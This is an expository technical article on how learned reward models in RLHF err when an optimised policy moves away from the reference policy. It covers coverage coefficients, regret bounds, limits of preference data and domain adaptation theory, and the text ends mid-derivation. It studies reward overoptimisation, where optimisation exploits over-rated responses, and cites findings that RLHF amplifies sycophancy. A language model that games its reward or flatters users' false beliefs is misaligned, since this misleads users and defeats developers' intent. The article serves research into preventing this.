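# Bounding reward model error when the optimised policy visits unfamiliar states

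## What is a learned reward, and why does its accuracy depend on the policy?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts, as a number, how good people would judge a piece of behaviour to be. Developers use reward models for goals they cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. Most people can still say which of two answers helps them more, so developers collect these judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train a language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one component of the longer training sequences that developers use today.

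People judge answers from one version of the language model. Training then changes that model, which may start to give answers of a kind that nobody judged. A reward model that was accurate on the old answers can be wrong on the new ones. Training also makes the problem worse than chance alone would, because it favours answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

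### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert's example is a thermostat for a room that should stay at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over the whole episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

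$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The usual set-up for a language model is much simpler. The prompt $x$ is the state. The whole response $y$, however long, is a single action, and the episode ends there. The response does not determine the next prompt, so there is nothing to discount, and the expected return of a policy is just the average reward of its responses:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r^*(x,y)\right].$$

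(Agents that act over many steps need the fuller description, and with it the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state and action.)

The thermostat's designer wrote its reward as a rule. For a language model, the true reward $r^*$ is whatever the designer wants maximised. The learner cannot observe $r^*$ directly, so it uses a learned reward $\hat r$ instead.

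### From comparisons to an optimised policy

The pipeline starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. In the standard account, given in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), the developer draws two responses to each prompt from this policy and a rater marks the better one. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose method later work followed, used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

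The developer then needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

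The formula uses only differences in reward, so raters' choices cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. The distance between $\hat r$ and $r^*$ is therefore defined only once that constant is fixed. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model so that the starting policy scores zero on average.

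With the reward model in hand, there are two common ways to use it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that responses with a high learned reward become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A weak penalty (small $\beta$) thus lets a modest lead in learned reward turn into an enormous gain in probability.

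Best-of-N does not change the policy's weights. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N optimises the learned reward more strongly. Both methods can optimise it too strongly. Gao and colleagues used a large fixed reward model in place of the true reward, and found that its score first rose and then fell as optimisation increased.

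### What the test error averages over

How accurate is a given reward model? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the most common measure, the mean squared difference between learned and true reward on responses from the reference policy:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\right].$$

Its square root $\varepsilon$ is the reward error. Each response counts in this average in proportion to how often the reference policy produces it, so a large mistake on a response that appears once in a thousand draws adds only a thousandth of its square. Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that developers cannot compute $\varepsilon$ from pairwise labels, because those labels don't give the values of $r^*$. Developers can measure loss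 or accuracy on held-out comparisons, but those comparisons also come from the reference policy.

A small artificial example makes the trouble concrete. Take one prompt, and let the reference policy produce two kinds of response.

| | Ordinary response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reference responses | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| True reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 0.5 | 1 |

The mean squared error is $0.999\times 0^2+0.001\times 1^2=0.001$, so the reward error, its square root, is about 0.032. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error this small makes the reward model look very accurate.

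The mistake would also be hard to detect from held-out comparisons. Two ordinary responses are equally good, and both rewards correctly give each a 50% chance of winning. Only about one pair in 500 compares a bad response with an ordinary one. In those pairs, the ordinary response has a 62% chance of winning under the true reward but 38% under the learned reward. Averaged over all pairs, the mistake adds roughly 0.0002 to a test loss of 0.69.

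A policy that maximises the learned reward produces only bad responses, because their learned reward is 1 and that of other responses is 0.5. Its true reward is 0, while the reference policy averages almost exactly 0.5 on both rewards. The mean squared error on the new policy's responses is 1, a thousand times the test figure, although the reward model is unchanged. Best-of-N approaches the same result gradually as N grows. It returns a bad response whenever at least one of the N draws is bad, which happens with probability $1-0.999^N$, or about 1% of the time for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues use a construction of this kind, with the errors on responses that the reference policy seldom produces, to prove that best-of-N can do badly when N is large.

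More comparisons would eventually expose the rare error, and a sufficiently flexible reward model could then correct it. But more data may not help if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. Suppose that quality depends only on a response's length $L$ and that the true reward is $2L-L^2$, which rises until $L=1$ and then declines. The reference policy writes responses with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight-line fit on that range is $L+\tfrac16$, with a root mean squared error of only 0.07, and even unlimited data from the reference policy would not change it. At $L=2$, however, the line gives 2.17, while the true reward is 0.

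Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward parameters that best fit the reference policy's responses are generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses. The two sets of parameters usually agree only at the first training step, when the policies are still identical.

A learned reward does not necessarily fail as soon as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training runs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, in which all 25,600 responses per run were checked against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average learned reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. But without an answer key, a developer has only the test error on old behaviour and some measure of how different the new behaviour is.

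### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The basic measure is the density ratio, the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and a new policy gives each half the time. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. The other common measures each summarise these ratios in a single number. The table gives those measures for this mild shift and for the policy that maximises the learned reward in the rare-error example.

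| Measure | Definition | Mild shift | Rare-error maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage coefficient, C | Average density ratio under the new policy | 2.78 | 1,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | C minus 1 | 1.78 | 999 |
| KL divergence | Average natural logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy | 0.51 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Total variation | Half the sum of absolute differences in probability | 0.4 | 0.999 |

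For the mild shift, C is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.78. C always equals the mean squared ratio under the reference policy, which here is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5 = 0.51. Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of responses.

The three divergences are cases of one formula, which Huang and colleagues give in their 2024 paper: average some function $f(w)$ of the density ratio under the reference policy. Taking $f(w)=w\log w$ yields the KL divergence, $(w-1)^2$ the chi-squared divergence and $|w-1|/2$ total variation. (Both that paper and the 2025 one on best-of-N halve the chi-squared divergence, which would make it 0.89 for the mild shift.)

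The three measures differ greatly in how sensitive they are to rare behaviour. If the bad response were ten times rarer, at 0.01% of reference responses, the maximiser's coverage coefficient would jump from 1,000 to 10,000. Its KL divergence would rise only from 6.9 to 9.2 nats, and its total variation would barely change because it is already close to its maximum of 1. In the rare-error example, the coverage coefficient C is exactly the factor by which the mean squared error grew. C also appears in the standard regret bound, which limits how much true reward a policy can lose.

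If the new policy produces a response that the reference policy never does, the density ratio is infinite, and so is C. Language models in principle give every possible response a positive probability, which keeps the ratios finite, but they can still be huge. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word fragments the model generates one at a time). If a new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more probable, the density ratio for the whole response is $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000.

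Prompts can shift as well as responses. Tang and colleagues define their coverage coefficient as the square root of C. They show that it is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy on the worst prompt. Suppose 10% of the labelled prompts were medical, but half of the prompts in use are. This is the mild shift again, so the change in prompts alone can multiply C by 2.78, even if the policy stays the same.

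### Errors that are already in the labels

All these measures compare new behaviour with old, regardless of whether the raters judged the old behaviour correctly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the learned reward will give higher scores to agreement even on the reference policy's own responses, where C is 1 and there is no shift.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study this case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can match the raters' choices exactly, which rules out scarce data and poor fit as causes of the bias. If raters favour agreeing answers over correcting ones, measured by average log-odds, the learned reward still gives agreement the higher mean score. A policy trained on that reward under a strong KL penalty then agrees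 with false beliefs more often than it did before training.

They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests or presses a mistaken view, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment does not show how much of the preference for agreeing answers came from raters, since finite data and imperfect fit also cause errors in real reward models.

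Random rater errors are a much smaller concern because they average out as the data grow. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why a consistent bias does not. They suggest stress as a possible cause. Raters who work under the same distressing conditions may all become biased in the same direction, so checking whether they agree with one another would not reveal the problem. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no measurements of the effect.

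It helps to split the error in two. Write $r_{\text{lab}}$ for the reward that the raters' choices would reveal given unlimited data. Then

$$\hat r-r^*=(\hat r-r_{\text{lab}})+(r_{\text{lab}}-r^*).$$

Testing a reward model on held-out labels from the same raters measures only the first term. A bound on distribution shift multiplies the measured error on reference behaviour, so it leaves out any error the test missed. Suppose the raters in the rare-error example had scored the bad responses at 1, and the learned reward had matched them perfectly. The measured error would be zero, and multiplying it by a coverage coefficient of 1,000 would still give zero, even though the optimised policy would produce only bad responses.

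## How much true reward can a given reward error cost?

From here on, we assume that the raters' choices reflect the true reward, so the reward error $\varepsilon$ includes every mistake on reference behaviour. We want to limit the regret, which is the true reward of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the optimised policy $\hat\pi$. The comparison policy may be the best possible policy or the reference policy. If it is the reference policy, a positive regret means that optimisation lowered the true reward.

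### Splitting the regret into three parts

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its average learned reward. Adding and subtracting the two learned averages gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{under-rating of }\pi^*}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learned advantage of }\pi^*}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{over-rating of }\hat\pi}.$$

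This identity holds for any two policies and any learned reward. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward, the comparison policy's learned advantage is zero or less, so all the regret comes from errors in the learned reward of the two policies. The learned advantage can be positive if the optimiser stopped early or was penalised for changing the policy.

In the rare-error example, if the comparison policy always gives the ordinary response, the under-rating is 0 because the learned reward for that response is correct. The learned advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the over-rating of the bad response is 1 − 0 = 1. The regret is the sum of these three terms, 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5.

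Over-rating is the dangerous part because the optimiser favours responses that the reward model over-rates. The comparison policy does not depend on the learned reward, so errors on its responses have no particular reason to lean towards over-rating or under-rating. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves the same three-part split for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and act over many steps, and calls the over-rating term "spurious correlation".

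The paper illustrates the effect with actions whose rewards the learner estimates by averaging noisy scores. In a numerical version, a prompt has 100 possible responses, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Ninety-nine responses have a true reward of 0.5 and receive 100 scores each. The last has a true reward of 0 and receives one score. Every estimate is correct on average, so a policy picked without looking at the estimates would have an average over-rating of zero. A policy that takes the highest estimate picks the last response about 23% of the time, even though only one of the 9,901 scores is for that response. When the policy picks it, its estimate is too high by about 1.3 on average.

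Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, put the asymmetry into a general bound. For any true objective $f$, any stand-in $\hat f$ and their respective maximisers $x^*$ and $\hat x$,

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\min_x\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\max_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

The minimum term in the bound is small if the proxy does not greatly underrate at least one good policy, but the maximum term is small only if the proxy does not greatly overrate any policy. A lot of data from one good policy therefore helps less than one might expect, because it determines that policy's value but leaves the others uncertain. Buckman and colleagues concede that the bound will be loose in some environments, but they expect it to be fairly tight in realistic ones. In realistic environments, bad policies vastly outnumber good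 ones and the data contain little information about most of the bad ones, so a policy chosen because the proxy overrates it will probably be bad.

### Carrying the error over to the new policy

The reward error is an average over reference responses, while the over-rating is an average over the optimised policy's responses. The density ratio $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ connects them. For one prompt, let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r^*(y)$ be the error on response $y$. Then

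$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,e(y)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\,e(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\,w\,e\,],$$

provided that the reference policy gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ produces. There are two standard ways to limit the right-hand side. One replaces every density ratio by the largest:

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le w_{\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|e|.$$

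The other uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The mean squared density ratio under the reference policy is the coverage coefficient $C$, so

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}=\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon.$$

Applying this to both policies and dropping the learned advantage gives the standard regret bound:

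$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Big(\sqrt{C(\pi^*)}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\Big)\,\varepsilon.$$

The table compares the two limits with the actual over-rating in four cases. In the mild shift, described earlier, answer A falls from 90% to 50% of responses and answer B rises from 10% to 50%.

| Case | Actual over-rating | Largest ratio × mean absolute error | √C × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-error example, maximiser | 1 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 | 31.6 × 0.0316 = 1 |
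| Rare-error example, best-of-100 | 0.095 | 95.2 × 0.001 = 0.095 | 3.14 × 0.0316 = 0.099 |
| Mild shift, both answers scored 0.1 too high | 0.1 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 1.67 × 0.1 = 0.17 |
| Mild shift, only B scored too high, by 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 1.67 × 0.158 = 0.26 |

Neither limit is always tighter. The one based on the largest ratio is tight when all the error is on the response whose probability grew most, and loose when the error is spread out. For language models, the version with $C$ is usually more useful. Huang and colleagues note in their best-of-N paper that the largest ratio can be exponentially big while $C$ stays modest, because a few very rare responses can set the maximum without adding much to the average.

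In best-of-N sampling, the density ratio is at most N, because the chance of returning a given response cannot exceed the chance of drawing it at least once, which is at most N times its reference probability. So $C\le N$, and the over-rating is at most $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon$. A developer can calculate this bound without computing any probabilities, but at N = 100 in the rare-error example it is 0.32, more than three times the actual over-rating.

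For the maximiser in that example, both limits equal the over-rating, but the regret is half as large. Including the comparison policy's share raises the standard bound to 1.03. The extra 0.03 accounts for errors on bad responses, which the comparison policy never produces. The rest of the slack comes from dropping the learned advantage of −0.5. A developer can keep this term, because the reward model can score samples from both policies, and doing so lowers the bound to 0.53.

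Without that extra measurement, the bound could hardly be lower. If the ordinary response's true and learned rewards were both 0.999 instead of 0.5, the reward error and coverage coefficients would stay the same and the maximiser would still choose the bad response, but the regret would be 0.999.

A refinement removes errors that cannot cause regret. Suppose the learned reward is 0.2 too high for every response to a prompt. The over-rating of one policy and the "under-rating" of the other (now −0.2) cancel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, therefore subtract from each reward its reference-policy average for the prompt. The centred error $e_c$ then averages zero under the reference policy, so

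$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e_c]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)\,e_c]\le\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}\;\varepsilon_c,$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the root mean square of $e_c$. The quantity $C-1$ is the chi-squared divergence, so this limit shrinks to zero as the policy returns to the reference, whereas $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ only shrinks to $\varepsilon$.

To promise anything before training, a developer needs a value of $C$ that covers whichever policy the optimiser ends up choosing. Lee and colleagues take, for each prompt, the rarest response that any candidate reward function would rank first, and average the inverse of its reference probability over prompts. With that coefficient, the regret of a policy that always picks the top-scoring response is at most $2\sqrt{C-1}\,\varepsilon_c$. A single very rare candidate can make this useless. (A cautious rule that subtracts a penalty for poor coverage needs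 only the comparison policy's coefficient.)

### Why a small test error is not enough

The regret stays at 0.5 even as the bad response becomes rarer. If the reference policy produces it with probability $p$, the reward error is $\sqrt p$ and the maximiser's coverage coefficient is $1/p$. The reward error falls from 0.01 when one response in ten thousand is bad to 0.001 when one in a million is, but the maximiser still produces only bad responses. For any positive threshold a developer sets for the reward error, there is therefore a case that meets it and still has a regret of 0.5.

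Capping the coverage coefficient $C$ at 1,000 prevents a policy from giving all its probability to a one-in-a-million response. It can give that response at most about $\sqrt{1000\times10^{-6}}$, or 3.2%, and it then loses less than 0.02 in true reward. The reward model must still be very accurate. If the coverage coefficient is 1,000 for the optimised policy and about 1 for the comparison policy, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires a reward error of about 0.003, a tenth of the error in the original example.

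One could instead assume that the learned reward is never off by more than some constant $c$ on any response, which would limit the regret to at most $2c$ with no condition on coverage. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects this assumption as unrealistic, because in many practical cases the stand-in reward and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. It assumes only that the learned or hand-written reward correlates with the true one under a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. In one example, a traffic simulator where a few automated cars help regulate the flow, the true goal is a short total commute and the stand-in reward is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but when a policy optimises average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes become longer than under the base policy.

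### A limit that no algorithm can beat

Maximising the learned reward outright is a crude thing to do, and a cleverer algorithm might avoid the loss. Huang and colleagues prove that it cannot always. Their algorithm may draw responses from the reference policy and look up their probabilities and learned rewards, but it receives no true rewards. Fix a prompt and a reference policy, and pick any number $C^*$ from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient that any policy can have. For every algorithm there is then a learned reward with error at most $\varepsilon$, a true reward, and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most $C^*$, such that

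$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ge\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}.$$

The largest possible coefficient is one divided by the probability of the rarest response. The condition on $C^*$ therefore requires a response with a probability of 1/16 or less, and every language model has many such responses.

The proof sets the learned reward to zero everywhere. The algorithm then has nothing to go on, and its output policy $\hat\pi$ stays the same whatever the true reward is. The next step is to choose the true reward that hurts this policy most for a given error. That choice makes $r^*(y)$ proportional to $(\pi^*(y)-\hat\pi(y))/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, scaled so that its root mean square under the reference policy is $\varepsilon$. The resulting regret is

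$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_y\frac{(\pi^*(y)-\hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}.$$

It remains to choose a comparison policy that makes the sum large. If the algorithm's policy is far enough from the reference policy that its coverage coefficient exceeds $C^*/8$, we compare it with the reference policy. The sum is then $C(\hat\pi)-1$, which is at least $C^*/16$ when $C^*\ge16$. Otherwise, we compare it with a mixture of the reference policy and a policy that always gives the rarest response, weighted so that the mixture's coefficient lies between $C^*/2$ and $C^*$. The sum is then at least $C^*/8$. The algorithm can therefore lose true reward either by moving far from the reference policy or by staying close to it, and the learned reward doesn't reveal which is the mistake.

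When both policies have coefficients of at most $C^*$, the standard bound allows a regret of $2\sqrt{C^*}\,\varepsilon$, eight times this minimum. Worst-case regret therefore scales as $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$, up to that constant. Some cautious selection rules keep regret within a constant factor of the minimum.

The result has less force for a typical reward model because the proof uses a learned reward of zero everywhere. That reward carries no information, while real reward models rank many responses correctly. The proof also allows the true reward to take any real value. With $C^*$ at a million and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives 25, which is impossible if true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

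A second construction by Huang and colleagues does keep rewards between 0 and 1, but it applies only to best-of-N. The reference policy produces one over-rated response with probability 1/(2N), so N draws include it at least 39% of the time. The learned reward gives this response the top score of 1, which is too high by $\min(\sqrt N\,\varepsilon, 1)$. The regret is at least 0.39 times that amount, or at least about 0.12 for N = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.03. This bound holds even when the reference policy gives the best response half the time, so good coverage of the best response does not prevent regret when a method selects the highest-scoring response.

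### What preference data can and cannot determine

So far $\varepsilon$ has been given, but in practice the reward is learned from choices between pairs of responses, which determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. These constants cancel out of the regret. Lee and colleagues also show that the mean squared error in the reward gap between two independent reference responses is exactly $2\varepsilon_c^2$, so knowing the gaps accurately would be enough to make the centred bound small.

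Raters' choices give information about reward differences only for the pairs they see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training matches the model's choice probabilities to the raters' as closely as it can, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. They find that learning is quicker when the comparisons connect the responses well. As an extreme case, suppose raters compare short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. Adding 10 to the learned reward of every long answer would leave the probability of every recorded choice unchanged, but a policy optimised against that reward would then produce only long answers.

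Bradley-Terry can also be the wrong model. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. No set of scores reproduces these preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that in all such cases the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that supplied the responses. In this example, if the policy hardly ever produces C, A's fitted reward is 1.39 higher than B's. If it produces B and C equally often and hardly ever A, A's fitted reward is 0.69 lower than B's, so the ranking of A and B reverses even though the raters' preferences are the same.

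Even when the model is right, large gaps are hard to measure because choice probabilities flatten out near 100%. If the better response wins with probability $q$, the gap is $g = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, and its slope with respect to $q$ is $\frac{1}{q(1-q)} = (1+e^{-g})(1+e^{g})$. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) uses a factor of the same form to bound how far an error in an estimated probability can distort the estimated cost of a single response. The last column below gives roughly how many times raters must compare the same two responses to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5.

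| Reward gap | Win probability | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 1,622 |

Almost all the information about a large reward gap between two responses comes from upsets, the comparisons in which the worse response wins. At a gap of 6, there is a 78% chance that a hundred comparisons contain no upset, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), earlier guarantees for learning from preferences needed a number of samples that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, which makes those guarantees uninformative once the range is moderately large. The paper's algorithm avoids this exponential growth by collecting new comparisons as it learns.

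*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that raters should compare responses of similar quality. If two responses differ in reward by 6, comparing them through two intermediate responses spaced 2 apart takes about 343 comparisons in total, instead of 1,622 direct ones, for the same precision.

Test loss is a poor guide to these errors. If the learned gap between two responses is 4, the error adds only 0.016 to the expected loss on that pair when the true gap is 8, but 1.3 when the true gap is 0, even though the gap is wrong by 4 in both cases. Getting a large gap wrong while keeping the order right does no harm to a policy that always takes the top response, but it matters under a KL penalty, where the probabilities depend on the size of the gap. With a penalty strength of 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy,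 the worse response gets a probability of 1.8% under the learned gap of 4, compared with 0.03% under the true gap of 8.

Coverage sets a limit at this stage too. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for every method that learns only from preferences collected in advance. The bound depends on the number of comparisons and on how well the policy that wrote the responses covers the target policy. If a different language model wrote the responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage.

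## Can domain adaptation theory bound the error on the new distribution?

The bound $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ becomes infinite if the new policy can produce a response that the reference policy never does. Yet many differences between two policies don't affect whether a reward model is right. Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that studies predictors trained on labelled data from one distribution, the source, and then used on another, the target, with few or no labels. For example, a spam filter might be trained on one group's email and then used on a new user's. For a reward model, the source is the reference policy's behaviour and the target is the optimised policy's. The theory compares the two distributions only through the mistakes that a given class of predictors could make.

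### The three-term bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard result, which applies to binary labels. A hypothesis $h$ assigns 0 or 1 to every input, and the learner chooses $h$ from a class $H$. An input could be a single response that raters mark as acceptable or not. It could also be a prompt with two responses, where the label records the winner and each candidate reward function defines a hypothesis that predicts the higher-scoring response wins.

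Let $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ be the probability that $h$ gets a source input wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_S(h,h')$ the probability that two hypotheses disagree on one. Define $\mathrm{err}_T$ in the same way for the target. Then every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The middle term is half the HΔH-divergence. Any two hypotheses in $H$ disagree on some set of inputs, and HΔH is the collection of all such sets. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the source and target probabilities of any one of them:

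$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|\mathrm{err}_S(h,h')-\mathrm{err}_T(h,h')\big|.$$

Half the divergence therefore lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda=\min_{h\in H}[\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_T(h)]$, is the combined error on both domains of $h^*$, the hypothesis in $H$ that minimises this sum.

Suppose the reference policy writes answers with an odd number of words, from 1 to 999, and a new policy writes answers with an even number, from 2 to 1,000, with every length equally likely under each policy. The two policies never produce the same answer, so the coverage coefficient is infinite and the total variation is 1. Suppose also that $H$ contains only rules of the form "acceptable if shorter than $t$ words". Two such rules disagree on an interval of lengths, and the two policies' probabilities for any interval differ by at most 1/500. If raters accept only answers shorter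 than 400 words, and accept all of those, $\lambda$ is zero and the error rises by at most 0.002.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreement: if $h$ is wrong on an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong on it too or $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. This gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{err}_T(h)&\le \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{err}_T(h,h^*)\\&\le \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{err}_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)\\&\le \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)+\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T).\end{aligned}$$

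The second line replaces the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on the target with their disagreement on the source. Both belong to $H$, so this adds at most half the divergence. The third line applies the triangle inequality again, on the source, and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

### Estimating the divergence without labels

The divergence depends only on the inputs, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled responses. The developer draws equal samples from the two policies, tags each response with its origin and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier in the class misclassifies a fraction $a$ of the source sample and $b$ of the target sample, the estimate is $2(1-a-b)$. If that classifier does no better than random guessing, $a+b=1$ and the estimate is zero. If it misclassifies 10% of each sample, the estimate is 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the error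 bound.

Computing the divergence requires the classifier that best separates the two policies' samples, and finding it is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Any classifier a developer finds gives only a lower limit on the divergence, but the bound needs an upper limit. Failing to separate the samples therefore does not prove that the policies are close.

Sampling error is a further problem. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound gains the term

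$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure and $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, with linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, for which $d$ is 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and $\delta=0.05$, the term is 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take almost 100 million reviews from each. They accordingly dropped this term and compared only the shape of the bound with the measured error. The shapes matched well: when they trained on one kind of product and tested on clothing, the error was higher for the kinds that were easier to tell apart from clothing.

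### A distance for real-valued rewards

Reward models output numbers, and Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to them. Let $R$ be a class of candidate reward functions and $\ell$ a loss that compares two rewards for the same response. The discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi)=\max_{r,r'\in R}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\ell(r,r')-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\ell(r,r')\Big|.$$

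For yes-or-no labels it equals half the HΔH-divergence. If the true reward belongs to $R$, then $\hat r$ and $r^*$ are one of the pairs in the maximum, so

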